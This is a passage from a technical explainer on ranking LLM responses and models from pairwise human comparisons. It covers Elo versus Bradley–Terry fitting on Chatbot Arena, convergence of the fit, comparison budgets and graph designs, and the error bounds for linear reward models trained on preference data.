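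Elo did better in Daynauth and colleagues' prediction test, however. They fitted each method to three quarters of the data and predicted how many of the remaining comparisons each model would win. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Elo scored 0.90 on the Arena data and Bradley–Terry 0.82, while both scored 0.87 on SLAM. They attribute this result to the uneven number of comparisons per model. The treatment of ties may also have contributed, since their Elo formula counts a tie as half a win and their Bradley–Terry likelihood includes only wins.

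Liu and colleagues found that Elo and maximum likelihood predicted almost equally well. They used 4,321 Arena votes on 20 models and averaged Elo scores over 1,000 orderings of the votes. The mean squared error was 0.1238 for Elo and 0.1234 for maximum likelihood. The rankings were also similar, except among models of nearly equal strength. Elo ranked Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, while maximum likelihood ranked Vicuna higher. Elo apparently favoured Koala because it had many wins over weak models, although Vicuna had lost less often to both stronger and weaker models.

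### Why Arena changed its method

Arena's own leaderboard went through the same change. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues launched the site with Elo ratings in May 2023 (*Chatbot Arena*). LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update from the group that ran the site, reports that the ratings varied considerably and that the team could not find a K that kept them stable and still let new models rise quickly. The team first averaged the ratings over 1,000 shuffled orders, which gave consistent scores. They also used the spread across orders as a confidence interval, but it was too wide because it described a single run of Elo.

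By then the site had over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, and LMSYS switched to a maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry fit. Elo suits chess because players improve and federations update ratings as games come in, whereas Arena had the whole history of votes and most of its models did not change. The average ratings and the ranking stayed almost the same after the switch, but the confidence intervals now reflected the number of votes and were wider for newer models.

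Arena still fits a Bradley–Terry model. LMArena, as the site was later called, released the current code as a package named Arena-Rank. The package can adjust for the style of the answers, and it calculates confidence intervals from a formula instead of refitting resampled votes. It also gives more weight to comparisons involving models that appear rarely. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this weighting widens the confidence intervals and so produces more ties. Arena now lists each model's rank spread, from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow.

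In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The fit now includes a term to correct for each bias. Such corrections are easy in a batch fit, because it can estimate the biases and the scores together. The scores from a batch fit also don't depend on the order of the votes, though they still depend on individual votes, as a later section discusses.

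### Solving the batch fit

When finite maximum-likelihood scores exist, the log-likelihood has a single peak, so any method that keeps climbing will reach the same scores. Hunter describes a simple one, the MM algorithm, which Zermelo had already used in 1929. It works with strengths (e to the power of the score):

new strength = old strength × (actual wins / expected wins).

An item's expected wins are calculated from the current strengths across all its comparisons. Its strength increases if it has won more often than expected, and the updates stop when actual and expected wins agree for every item.

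For example, suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four, and B beats C in three out of four. If all strengths start at 1, A is expected to win two comparisons but wins three, so its strength rises to 1.5. B is expected to win four and does, so its strength stays at 1. C is expected to win two but wins one, so its strength falls to 0.5. The next round gives strengths of 1.875, 0.9375 and 0.375. The ratio of A's strength to B's has gone from 1 to 1.5 to 2, and it will converge to 3, the observed odds of A beating B.

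MM stands for minorization–maximization. In each round, the algorithm replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that equals it at the current scores and never exceeds it elsewhere. It then moves to the scores that maximize this function, so the likelihood never falls from one round to the next.

Hunter tested an extension of the MM method on a season of 36 car races with 83 drivers. It converged in 26 rounds and about 0.2 million arithmetic operations. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the likelihood, needed MM steps at the start and took about 14 million operations in total.

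In some extensions of the model, the likelihood has more than one peak. Liu and colleagues add an ability for each annotator, which is negative for someone who tends to choose the worse answer. Reversing the signs of all scores and abilities leaves the likelihood unchanged, so in one test with five random starts, two runs gave one ranking and three gave its reverse. Requiring the abilities to sum to 1 fixed this. When Liu and colleagues corrupted the votes of some annotators, the extended model had about 30% as much ranking inconsistency as Elo or plain maximum likelihood.

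### When the optimiser stops too early

The batch fit can also look unstable if the optimiser has not finished. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2019), in *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data*, prove that the number of rounds needed grows at most in proportion to

(largest number of comparisons for any item) / λ₂.

The bound has the same form for MM and for ordinary gradient descent on the whole dataset. The ratio is about 1 for 100 items with every pair compared once, and about 2,000 for a chain of 100 items. It is about 1,300 for two groups of 50 with every pair compared within each group but only one pair compared between them. Repeating every comparison ten times doesn't change these ratios, so more labels in the same pattern don't speed up the fit.

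In the two-group example, with ten comparisons per pair, suppose the results inside each group are evenly split and the item from the first group wins seven of the ten comparisons that link the groups. The maximum-likelihood gap between the groups is then ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If MM starts with all scores equal, the gap is only about 0.03 after 100 rounds and 0.27 after 1,000.

In one of their experiments, Vojnovic and colleagues stopped when no score changed by more than 0.0001 in a round. Here, that rule would stop the run after about 1,200 rounds, with a gap of 0.31. A run that started from an earlier fit with a gap of 1.5 would stop with the gap still close to 1.5. The two runs would produce very different gaps from the same data, and someone who saw only the scores could easily conclude that more comparisons were needed.

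An easy way to check whether the fit has converged is to run it from different starting scores. Another is to compare actual and expected wins across any weak link, which in this example would show seven actual wins against 5.8 expected. If the fit hasn't converged, Newton's method with a safeguard is usually better for sets of up to a few thousand items, since it needs far fewer rounds and the extra arithmetic takes little computing time.

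A weak prior can slow the fit further. Vojnovic and colleagues show that the number of rounds can grow without limit as the prior weakens, even when the fit would converge quickly on the same data without a prior. On a well-connected graph, the slow part is the constant common to all the scores, which doesn't affect the ranking. They fix this by rescaling the strengths after each round.

### When running updates are the right choice

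Online updates make sense when the items being ranked change over time. A maximum-likelihood fit weights old and new comparisons equally, so it averages a player's past and present strength. Online scores never converge, which Arena describes as both a drawback and a benefit, because it lets them follow a changing distribution. Arena used online scores in a red-teaming game that ranked players, models and target phrases together.

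K should then reflect how fast the items change, because a larger K follows a change sooner but leaves a larger fluctuation.

If an item changes at known times, it is better to treat each version as a separate item. LMSYS did this with GPT-4 when it adopted the batch fit, and the scores of the March and June 2023 versions differed by about 50 points. The responses in a preference dataset are fixed texts, so there is normally no reason to rank them with running updates.

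## Calculating how many comparisons a fixed set of responses needs

With too few comparisons, a ranking can be mostly luck even if its scores are finite and the fit has converged. The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on how far apart the responses are in quality.

### Two responses

Suppose a proportion p of people prefer the better of two responses, and we ask n people. The share who choose the better response averages p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.645 standard errors below its average 5% of the time. The majority is therefore right 95% of the time when p lies 1.645 standard errors above one half. Solving for n gives

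n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

For p = 75% this is 2.71 × 0.1875 / 0.0625, or about 8. For other confidence levels we replace 1.645 with 1.28 (90%) or 2.33 (99%).

| People who prefer the better response | Score gap | Comparisons for 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 39 | 65 | 130 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 163 | 268 | 536 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 4,104 | 6,761 | 13,524 |

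The normal approximation is slightly inaccurate for the smallest numbers of people. For p = 75%, an exact calculation gives a correct majority 92.9% of the time with seven people and 95.1% with nine.

The logistic curve has a slope of ¼ at zero, so for a small score gap Δ we have p − ½ ≈ Δ/4, while p(1 − p) stays close to ¼. Putting both into the formula gives

n ≈ 4 × 1.645² / Δ² = 10.8 / Δ².

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of comparisons. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% only doubles it, so a planner should put more effort into guessing the gap than into choosing a confidence level. In the earlier example of five responses, the third and fourth were 0.05 apart, and ordering them would take about 4,300 comparisons.

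### Comparisons with other responses also count

With more than two responses, we also learn about A and B from their comparisons with the other responses. The arithmetic is the same as for an electrical circuit if we treat each comparison as a wire whose conductance is its Fisher information, p(1 − p). The variance of the fitted gap between A and B is then approximately the effective resistance between them, which is the resistance a meter would measure if connected to A and B.

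Suppose all the responses are about equally good, so that each comparison has a conductance of ¼. Ten comparisons of A with B give a resistance of 4/10, or 0.4. If A and B are never compared directly but each is compared with C 20 times, the two links have a resistance of 0.2 each, which adds up to 0.4 in series. The indirect route therefore needs 40 comparisons to match ten direct ones. But when people compare every pair of d responses m times, there are many indirect routes in parallel, and the resistance between two responses falls from 4/m for the direct link alone to 8/(dm). With ten responses, the indirect evidence cuts the variance to a fifth.

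In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han and colleagues prove that this approximation becomes exact as the set grows, if the graph is well connected and the comparisons are not too concentrated on a few items. They tested it by simulating results for a network of 124,005 professional tennis matches between 1,076 players, who had between 21 and 1,503 matches each. For nine pairs of players, four of which had never met, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap 93.6% to 96.4% of the time.

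The approximation did worse in a simulation where 20 of about 8,000 items had far more comparisons than the rest. The errors among those 20 became very small, but the confidence intervals shrank even faster and too often missed the true gap.

### How the total grows with the number of responses

Shah and colleagues bound the squared error of the maximum-likelihood scores, added up over all d items. It is at most of order

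d / (λ₂ n),

where λ₂ belongs to the Laplacian divided by n. When people compare all pairs equally often, λ₂ is 2/(d − 1) and the bound is of order d²/n. Shah and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d²/n that applies to every estimation method and every choice of pairs. Even comparison is therefore as good as any fixed design, apart from constant factors.

No design has a larger λ₂ than this. Each comparison adds 1 to the diagonal entries of two items, so after division by n the diagonal entries sum to 2, and so do the eigenvalues. One eigenvalue is zero, so the other d − 1 average 2/(d − 1), and λ₂, the smallest of them, can't exceed that average.

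Dividing d²/n by the number of items, d, gives an average squared error of order d/n per item. Precision therefore depends on the number of comparisons per item, so 100 responses need about ten times as many comparisons as 10 responses for the same precision. If the items are equally good, the circuit calculation gives a total squared error of about 2(d − 1)²/n, so getting the typical error of ten scores down to 0.2 takes about 400 comparisons.

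Shah and colleagues show that having people choose the best of m responses, instead of the better of two, improves only the constant factor in this growth, as long as m stays small.

### Complete, star and chain designs

The number of comparisons needed can depend heavily on the shape of the comparison graph. In a star, people compare one response with each of the others. In a chain, they compare each response only with its neighbours. The table compares these two designs with a complete graph, where people compare every pair, and with two complete groups of five joined by a single link. All four designs have ten about equally good responses and the same total number of comparisons.

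| Design | Scaled λ₂ | Comparisons needed, by the λ₂ bound | By average error | By the least certain pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 0.222 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 0.111 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Chain | 0.011 | 20 | 3.7 | 9 |
| Two groups, one link | 0.014 | 16 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

The last three columns are multiples of the number of comparisons the complete graph needs. For the chain, they range from 3.7 to 20, which is a large difference when setting a budget.

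The λ₂ bound is much higher because it counts every kind of error as the worst kind. Ten scores can differ in nine independent patterns, one for each non-zero eigenvalue, and the squared error in each pattern is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. In the complete graph this error is 4.5 for every pattern, or 40.5 in total. In the chain it ranges from 92 down to 2.3 and totals 148.5. The largest value, 92, is for a gradual drift from one end of the chain to the other, in which small errors on successive links add up. The λ₂ bound uses 92 for all nine patterns, which gives a total of 828. Dividing 828 and 148.5 by 40.5 gives the ratios of 20 and 3.7.

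The total of 148.5 is the trace of the Laplacian's pseudo-inverse, the matrix with the same patterns but the reciprocals of the non-zero eigenvalues. Shah and colleagues prove that this trace governs the squared error when judges report the size of each difference as a noisy number, and they conjecture the same for choices. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) nearly settle the conjecture for the case where every link has many comparisons. They show that the squared relative error in the strengths grows with the average resistance over all pairs, with upper and lower bounds that agree up to a logarithm and a factor for the dynamic range. The average resistance is the trace multiplied by 2/(d − 1), so in both results the squared error grows with the trace.

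For planning, it is better to estimate average error from the trace and the error for a particular pair from the resistance between its two responses. The gap between the λ₂ bound and the trace grows quickly with the size of the set. A chain of 100 responses would need about 2,000 times as many comparisons as the complete graph according to the λ₂ bound, but 34 times as many according to the trace.

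A chain still measures the gap between neighbours exactly as well as a complete graph with the same total number of comparisons, because every comparison in a chain is between neighbours. This would be useful if we already knew roughly which responses were neighbours, which is the idea behind choosing pairs adaptively.

The complete graph compares every pair, so 100 responses need at least 4,950 comparisons. For small budgets, Shah and colleagues prefer sparse graphs called expanders, which compare each response with a few others spread well across the set. Expanders have an error of the same order as the complete graph's.

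### A small average error can hide a wrong winner

Suppose we fit scores to 100 responses. The mean squared error is 0.01 whether every score is off by 0.1 or 99 are exactly right and one is off by 1. In the second case, if the best response is scored 1 too low and the runner-up is only 0.5 behind, best-of-100 will pick the wrong one.

This happens most easily to items with few comparisons. Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, ranked the 83 drivers in the car-racing season that Hunter had used. Their unregularised method put P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second because each had done well in the only race he entered and had no other results to lower his score.

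Getting the order right therefore requires controlling the largest error, as Fang and colleagues explain, and this is bigger than a typical error. If the errors for d items are roughly normal, the largest is about √(2 ln d) standard errors, or about 3 for 100 items. With n comparisons, the squared standard error is of order d/n, so the square of the largest error is of order d ln d / n. This must be smaller than Δ², where Δ is the gap we want to resolve, so n must be at least of order d ln d / Δ².

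Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, derive how many comparisons of randomly chosen pairs are needed to identify the top K of d items exactly. The boundary gap Δ is the difference between the strengths of items K and K + 1, divided by the largest strength. With a fixed dynamic range, on the order of d log d / Δ² comparisons are enough, and an earlier lower bound shows that no method can succeed with a smaller order of comparisons.

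The theorem can be used to adjust a comparison budget but not to set one by itself, because it doesn't give the constant factor. If a pilot on 50 responses found the top five reliably, 100 responses with the same boundary gap should need about 2.4 times as many comparisons.

Two methods achieve this order. One is maximum likelihood with a penalty on the sum of squared scores. The other is the spectral method, which is Negahban and colleagues' Rank Centrality. It ranks items by a random walk:

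1. Start at any item and pick one of its opponents at random.
2. Move there with a probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the opponent won. Otherwise stay.
3. Repeat, and score each item by the share of time the walk spends on it.

If A beats B in three comparisons out of four, the walk moves from B to A with probability 0.75 and back with probability 0.25, so it spends three quarters of its time on A. This 3 to 1 ratio matches the maximum-likelihood strengths. When items have different numbers of opponents, the walk has to stay put more often at items with fewer. In practice, a computer finds the long-run shares directly as an eigenvector.

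Negahban and colleagues simulated 400 items whose strengths differed by a factor of up to 10, and found that Rank Centrality was about as accurate as maximum likelihood. Both methods' errors fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per pair. Ranking items by win rate was less accurate. Its error levelled off above zero no matter how many times each chosen pair was compared, because an item's win rate depends on which opponents it happened to get.

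### Why the full order may never be worth buying

A full ranking has to get the top K right for every K, so the number of comparisons it needs depends on the smallest gap between neighbouring responses. If d responses are evenly spaced over a fixed range, that gap, Δ, shrinks in proportion to 1/d, and d log d / Δ² grows in proportion to d³ log d. Doubling the number of responses then takes more than eight times as many comparisons.

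In *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen and colleagues study how the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order falls as comparisons are added, for items that are roughly evenly spaced. The rate depends on the average number of comparisons per pair multiplied by the gap between neighbouring items. While this product is below about 1, the number of misordered pairs falls only in inverse proportion to its square root, so halving the errors takes four times the data. Above 1, the number falls exponentially. A ranking that keeps improving slowly is probably still in the first regime, and may need many more comparisons before the last few errors disappear.

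Those last swaps are also the least harmful. If we choose the worse of two responses that are 0.05 apart, 49% of people would have made the same choice. Negahban and colleagues use an error measure that weights each swapped pair by the squared difference in strength, so swaps between near-equals hardly count. A simpler version is to fix a tolerance in advance and require the right order only for pairs that are further apart than that. The number of comparisons then depends on the tolerance rather than on the smallest gap in the set, which nobody knows.

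### What a wide dynamic range does to the constants

All these results leave out a constant factor that grows with the dynamic range, because lopsided comparisons carry little information. The published constants are very pessimistic. With a range of 3 units, the best response beats the worst 95% of the time. Compared with equally good responses, this range raises Shah and colleagues' upper bound by a factor of 31. Hendrickx and colleagues' bound grows with the square of the strength ratio, a factor of about 400, and Negahban and colleagues' bound grows with the fifth power, a factor of about 3 million.

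The circuit calculation gives a much smaller figure. For 20 responses evenly spaced over 3 units, with every pair compared equally often, the variance of the estimated gap between the top two is only 1.6 times what it would be if all 20 were equally good. The factor is 1.2 in the middle of the range. Like the earlier theorem on finite scores, the bounds assume the widest gap everywhere, but most responses in a real set have several close opponents. Bong and Rinaldo give a better error bound, whose constant depends only on the gaps between items that people compare.

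A wider range can reduce the number of comparisons needed if the gaps widen with it. Spreading the same 20 responses over 10 units instead of 3 makes the variance of the estimated gap between the top two responses 2.7 times as large. But the gap is also 3.3 times as wide, and the number of comparisons needed falls with the square of the gap, so finding the best response takes about a quarter as many. Ranking takes many comparisons when two good responses are close together and far above the rest. Comparisons with the other responses then give almost no information about which of the two is better, so nearly all the evidence has to come from comparing them directly.

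### A full budget for 20 responses

Suppose we want to rank 20 responses to one prompt, and we guess that their scores are evenly spaced over 3 units. Neighbours are then 3/19, or 0.158, apart, and people prefer the better of two neighbours 54% of the time. One round, in which people compare every pair once, takes 190 comparisons. The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out p(1 − p) for every pair from the guessed scores. It is 0.248 for neighbours and 0.045 for the best and worst.
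2. Build the Laplacian with these weights and calculate its pseudo-inverse, which any numerical package can do.
3. For responses i and j, add the i-th and j-th diagonal entries and subtract twice the entry in row i and column j. This is the effective resistance for one round. It comes to 0.64 for the top two and 0.48 for the middle two.
4. Divide by the number of rounds m to get the variance of the fitted gap, and choose m so that the true gap is enough standard errors above zero.

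To get the top two in the right order 95% of the time, we need 0.158 / √(0.64/m) to be at least 1.645, so m must be about 70. Allowing for the small chance that the third response comes out on top raises this to 71. The first row of the table comes from the chance that a response wins or loses all its comparisons. The other rows come from the same calculation as above, adding up the chances of all the swaps that would make the result wrong.

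| What should be right at least 95% of the time | Rounds | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All scores are finite | 1 | 190 |
| Every pair at least 1 unit apart is in the right order | 4 | 760 |
| The response ranked first is within 0.5 of the best | 5 | 950 |
| The top five are the right five | 58 | about 11,000 |
| The response ranked first is the best | 71 | about 13,500 |
| The full order is right | 170 | about 32,300 |

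Accepting a response within half a unit of the best reduces the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 14, but the accepted response may lose to the best one up to 62% of the time. This trade-off is often worthwhile for best-of-N sampling.

Identifying the top five responses takes slightly fewer comparisons here than identifying the single best one. The boundary gap is 0.158 in both cases, but the fifth and sixth responses have close opponents both above and below them, so their comparisons are more informative.

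The figures for the exact targets depend heavily on the guess that the scores are evenly spaced. If the 20 scores were scattered at random over the same 3 units, the smallest gap between neighbours would average 3/399, or 0.0075. With a gap that small, people would prefer the better response 50.2% of the time. Ranking that pair correctly 95% of the time would take over 4 million comparisons in full rounds, or about 190,000 if people compared only those two responses. The figures for the tolerance targets would change much less.

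A sensible procedure is to run two or three rounds, fit the scores, and repeat the calculation using the fitted gaps instead of the guesses. Gaps fitted from so few rounds have standard errors of about 0.5. This noise tends to spread the scores out, so the second estimate of the comparisons needed will usually be too low unless we first shrink the scores towards their average.

All these numbers also assume that the choices are independent and that each has the same p. If a few annotators make most of the choices and have different tastes, the ranking will need more comparisons than calculated.

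## Extending the calculation to a reward model that scores unseen responses

The calculation so far gives each response its own score, but a typical preference dataset has too few comparisons for that. If people compare two responses to each of 10,000 prompts, the comparison graph has 20,000 points but only 10,000 links, so it splits into 10,000 disconnected pairs and no response has a finite score. Arena, by contrast, has many votes on few models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* cites a set of 1.7 million votes on 130 models, so each model appears in over 26,000 of them on average.

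Reward models trained on one comparison per prompt rank new responses much better than chance. They can do this because the same parameters produce every score.

### Shared features in place of links

A language model turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, the features φ(x, y). Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. The simplest reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

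r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y).

The score gap between two responses is then w·(φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)), so fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, trace this approach to work by Springall in 1973 and note that sports analysts use it to rate a team before it has played.

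Suppose there are only two features, correctness and detail. On one prompt, two responses differ by 1 in correctness, and 73% of people prefer the more correct one. On another prompt, two responses differ by 1 in detail, and 62% prefer the more detailed one. The weights are then about 1 and 0.5. On a third prompt, one response is ahead by 1 in correctness and the other by 1 in detail. Nobody has compared these two responses, but the model scores the more correct one 0.5 higher and gives it a 62% chance of being preferred.

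This prediction assumes that correctness and detail carry the same weights on all three prompts, and that no other feature matters. If people want detail in a tutorial and brevity in a text message, a single weight for detail is wrong for both, and more comparisons won't fix it. A deeper network can let the weight depend on the prompt, but it then has more to learn from the same comparisons.

Part of the ranking can also remain undetermined when features always vary together in the training pairs. If one response in every pair exceeds the other by the same amount in correctness and in detail, the data determine only the sum of the two features' weights. The model could then rank a correct, brief response either above or below a wrong, detailed one. Similarly, a disconnected comparison graph leaves the order of responses in different components undetermined.

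The matrix that takes over from the Laplacian is

Σ = average over all comparisons of (feature difference)(feature difference)ᵀ.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that a list of items is the special case in which every response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others. Σ is then the Laplacian divided by the number of comparisons. In general, an eigenvalue of zero means that some combination of features never differs between the two responses in a training pair, and a small eigenvalue means that some combination rarely does.

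### When the weights are finite

Albert and Anderson proved a version of the Zermelo–Ford condition for logistic regression in 1984. The maximum-likelihood weights are finite and unique if and only if every choice of w other than zero ranks at least one training pair the wrong way round. If some w ranks every pair correctly, or ranks some correctly and ties the rest, doubling it always raises the likelihood, so there is no maximum.

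With one feature per response, this is the Zermelo–Ford condition again. If w is 1 for the responses in any chosen group and 0 for the others, it ranks or ties every pair correctly unless a response outside the group has beaten one inside it. Conversely, if some w ranks or ties every pair correctly, no other response has beaten any of those with the highest weight.

For other features, we can't use a graph to tell whether the reward model's weights have finite maximum-likelihood values, but we can use a linear program. The program finds the w that maximises the sum of w·(chosen − rejected) over all pairs, with no term below zero and every weight between −1 and 1. The model's weights have finite maximum-likelihood values if the maximum is zero and Σ has no zero eigenvalue, but not if the maximum is above zero.

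How many comparisons this takes depends mainly on the number of features, q. With coin-flip labels and no more pairs than features, we can usually solve w·(chosen − rejected) = 1 for all the pairs at once, so a perfect fit is almost guaranteed. Each further pair makes a perfect fit less likely. Cover found in the 1960s that the chance is 50% at two comparisons per feature. For 4,096 features this is 8,192 comparisons, and the chance falls quickly around that point, from about 95% at 8,040 comparisons to 5% at 8,340.

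Real labels carry information, and then it takes more. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, derived the threshold for features that follow a normal distribution. The weights become finite when q/n falls below

the minimum over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²].

Here Z is a standard normal variable. V has the magnitude of another standard normal variable, and is positive if the better response wins the comparison and negative if it loses. In simulations with 4,000 observations, the switch came where the formula predicts. The table applies the formula to preference data, using the standard deviation of the true score gaps as the measure of their spread.

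| Spread of true score gaps | How often the better response wins | Comparisons per feature | Comparisons for 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 8,192 |
| 1 | 67% | 2.3 | 9,300 |
| 2 | 78% | 2.9 | 11,900 |
| 4 | 87% | 4.5 | 18,500 |

Better labels require more comparisons to reach the threshold because labels with few contradictions are easier to fit perfectly. This is also why a perfectly consistent judge got infinite scores. The threshold is therefore a poor measure of whether a dataset is good enough. The ranking may already be useful below it, and just above it the weights are finite but very noisy.

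The threshold does matter for choosing statistical tools. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that recent corrections for the errors of maximum likelihood with many features don't apply on the side of the threshold where the estimate is infinite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold result from normal features to the wider family of elliptical distributions. A language model's features need not belong to that family, so it is safer to run the linear program on the actual data.

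### What picks the ranking when every training pair fits

A large network can usually fit all its training pairs. Once it does, doubling the weights in its last layer always lowers the loss. As in the linear case, there is no best set of parameters to converge to, so the result depends on how and when training ends.

This affects the order of unseen responses as well as the size of the scores. Suppose that in nine of ten training pairs, the chosen response has 1 more unit of correctness, and in the tenth it has 1 more unit of detail. Any two positive weights rank all ten pairs correctly. In a new pair, response E has 3 more units of detail than response F and 1 fewer unit of correctness. E ranks higher only if the weight on correctness is less than three times the weight on detail.

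Gradient descent from zero first moves the weight on correctness nine times as fast as the weight on detail, because nine of the ten training pairs contribute to its gradient. F therefore scores higher than E early in training. As the score gaps in those nine pairs widen, their gradients shrink, and the weight on detail grows relative to the weight on correctness. With small steps, E overtakes F when the weight on correctness reaches about 3.2 and the weight on detail about 1.07. The model ranks all ten training pairs correctly throughout, so training accuracy doesn't show that the order of E and F has changed.

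A penalty on the squared weights has a similar effect. A strong penalty keeps F ahead, and a weak one puts E ahead. The data don't support either ranking over the other. Stopping early and adding a penalty both amount to assumptions about which rankings are plausible, much like the priors used earlier to rank unconnected items.

The starting weights also affect how the model ranks unseen responses. If a third feature never differs within a training pair, gradient descent never changes its weight. The random starting value of that weight then determines the order of two new responses that differ mainly in that feature. This is one reason retrained models disagree.

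### The error bound for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues avoid infinite weights by capping the length of w at a fixed number B. They also assume that the features are fixed, as if developers trained only the last layer of the network, and that no feature vector is longer than L. Let ŵ be the fitted weights and w the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(ŵ − w)) ≤ C √((q + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²),

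where γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)) and C is a constant that they don't specify. The number λ can be any positive value, and it can be zero if Σ has no zero eigenvalue. I is the identity matrix.

When λ is zero, the square of the left side is the average squared error of the fitted score gaps over the training pairs. Three things matter on the right side.

Dimension is the simplest. The squared error is proportional to q/n, so twice as many features need twice as many comparisons.

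The reward range enters through γ, the value of p(1 − p) at a gap of LB. For pairs, 2LB looks like the right gap, because two scores between −LB and LB can be that far apart, and Zhu and colleagues use 2LB in the corresponding theorem for rankings of several responses. If the largest possible gap is 3, 1/γ² is 490, compared with 16 when all responses are equally good. The same 31-fold increase appears in Shah and colleagues' bound, for the same reason.

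Coverage, meaning which feature differences the training pairs contain, is easy to overlook because Σ is on the left side. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training pairs differ by 1 in correctness only and 10 differ by 1 in detail only, and all the responses are about equally good. The standard error is √(4/990), or 0.06, for the weight on correctness and √(4/10), or 0.63, for the weight on detail. Averaged over the training pairs, the typical error is 0.09. For a new pair that differs by 1 in detail only, the error is seven times as large. A policy that learns to write more detailed answers will produce such pairs.

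Zhu and colleagues prove that this can lead to a poor choice of response. They construct a case with four responses in which picking the one with the highest maximum-likelihood score loses at least 0.1 units of reward on average, however many comparisons there are. A response with little data may get a high score by chance, and picking the highest score favours such responses. Their remedy, pessimistic maximum likelihood, scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the error bound. In the same case, its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This method can't be used directly with a neural network, but they suggest that the usual penalty for moving a policy far from its starting point has a similar effect.

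### A direct calculation for planning

The unknown constant C makes the bound useless as a budget. As with fixed sets of responses, we can get a more realistic figure from the Fisher information. When n is much larger than q, the average squared error of the gaps is about

q / (n × average p(1 − p)).

For evenly matched responses this is 4q/n. Comparing every pair of d items equally often gives 4(d − 1)/n, the same formula with q = d − 1, because fixing the constant leaves d − 1 free scores.

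The error determines the share of pairs the model orders correctly. If the true gaps and the errors are both roughly normal, with standard deviations s and e, that share is 1 − arctan(e/s)/π. The table assumes 4,096 features and s = 2, for which p(1 − p) averages 0.15.

| Comparisons | Typical error in a score gap | Unseen pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.74 | 89% |
| 100,000 | 0.52 | 92% |
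| 400,000 | 0.26 | 96% |

These percentages measure agreement with the true order. Even a perfect model would match only 78% of individual choices at this spread, because people choose the better response only 78% of the time. The figures assume that the unseen pairs vary in the same directions as the training pairs. The first row is a little optimistic because 50,000 isn't that much larger than 4,096.

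For a typical error of 0.5, this calculation gives about 109,000 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues' bound, which allows gaps of up to 6, gives 2.7 billion times C². Most of the difference comes from treating every comparison as if the gap were 6.

You may well need fewer comparisons than the table suggests if people's preferences depend on only a few features. Without such an assumption, no method can improve on a squared error of order q/n. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that if only k features have non-zero weights, the best possible order falls to (k/n) ln(q/k). For 50 relevant features out of 4,096, k ln(q/k) is about 220, so the number of comparisons could fall by a factor of nearly 20, ignoring constants.

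Finding the best 50 features by trying every combination is impossible in practice. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero, achieves close to the same rate under some conditions on Σ. Yao and colleagues found that methods of this kind improved accuracy on both simulated and language-model preference data. However, the 4,096 numbers inside a language model don't each represent a separate quality, such as price or camera quality, so even a simple preference could depend on a mixture of all of them. In that case, assuming that only 50 matter would not help.

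### Connectivity between training and test pairs

Neither q nor n shows whether the training pairs suit the responses that the model will later have to score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose a measure for this, which they call the connectivity degree. Take two scoring functions f and g that the model could represent. Calculate how much they disagree about score gaps on the training pairs, and how much they disagree on the test responses:

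connectivity = smallest value over all f and g of (average squared difference between their gaps on training pairs) / (variance of f − g among test responses to the same prompt).

If connectivity is small, there are two functions that are nearly the same on the training data but rank the test responses differently, so we can't use the comparisons to choose between them.

When d items are scored separately and weighted equally in the test, connectivity is d times λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian divided by n. For the ten-response designs in the previous section, connectivity is 2.2 for the complete graph, 1.1 for the star and 0.11 for the chain.

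For linear rewards, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares Σ for the training pairs with Σ for the test responses. When the test consists of particular pairs, Pukdee and colleagues put the average squared difference on those pairs in the denominator. Suppose detail accounts for 1% of the training pairs, as in the earlier example, but half of the test pairs. The ratio is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for correctness and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for detail, so connectivity is 0.02, the smaller of the two. If the training and test pairs came from the same distribution, connectivity would be 1.

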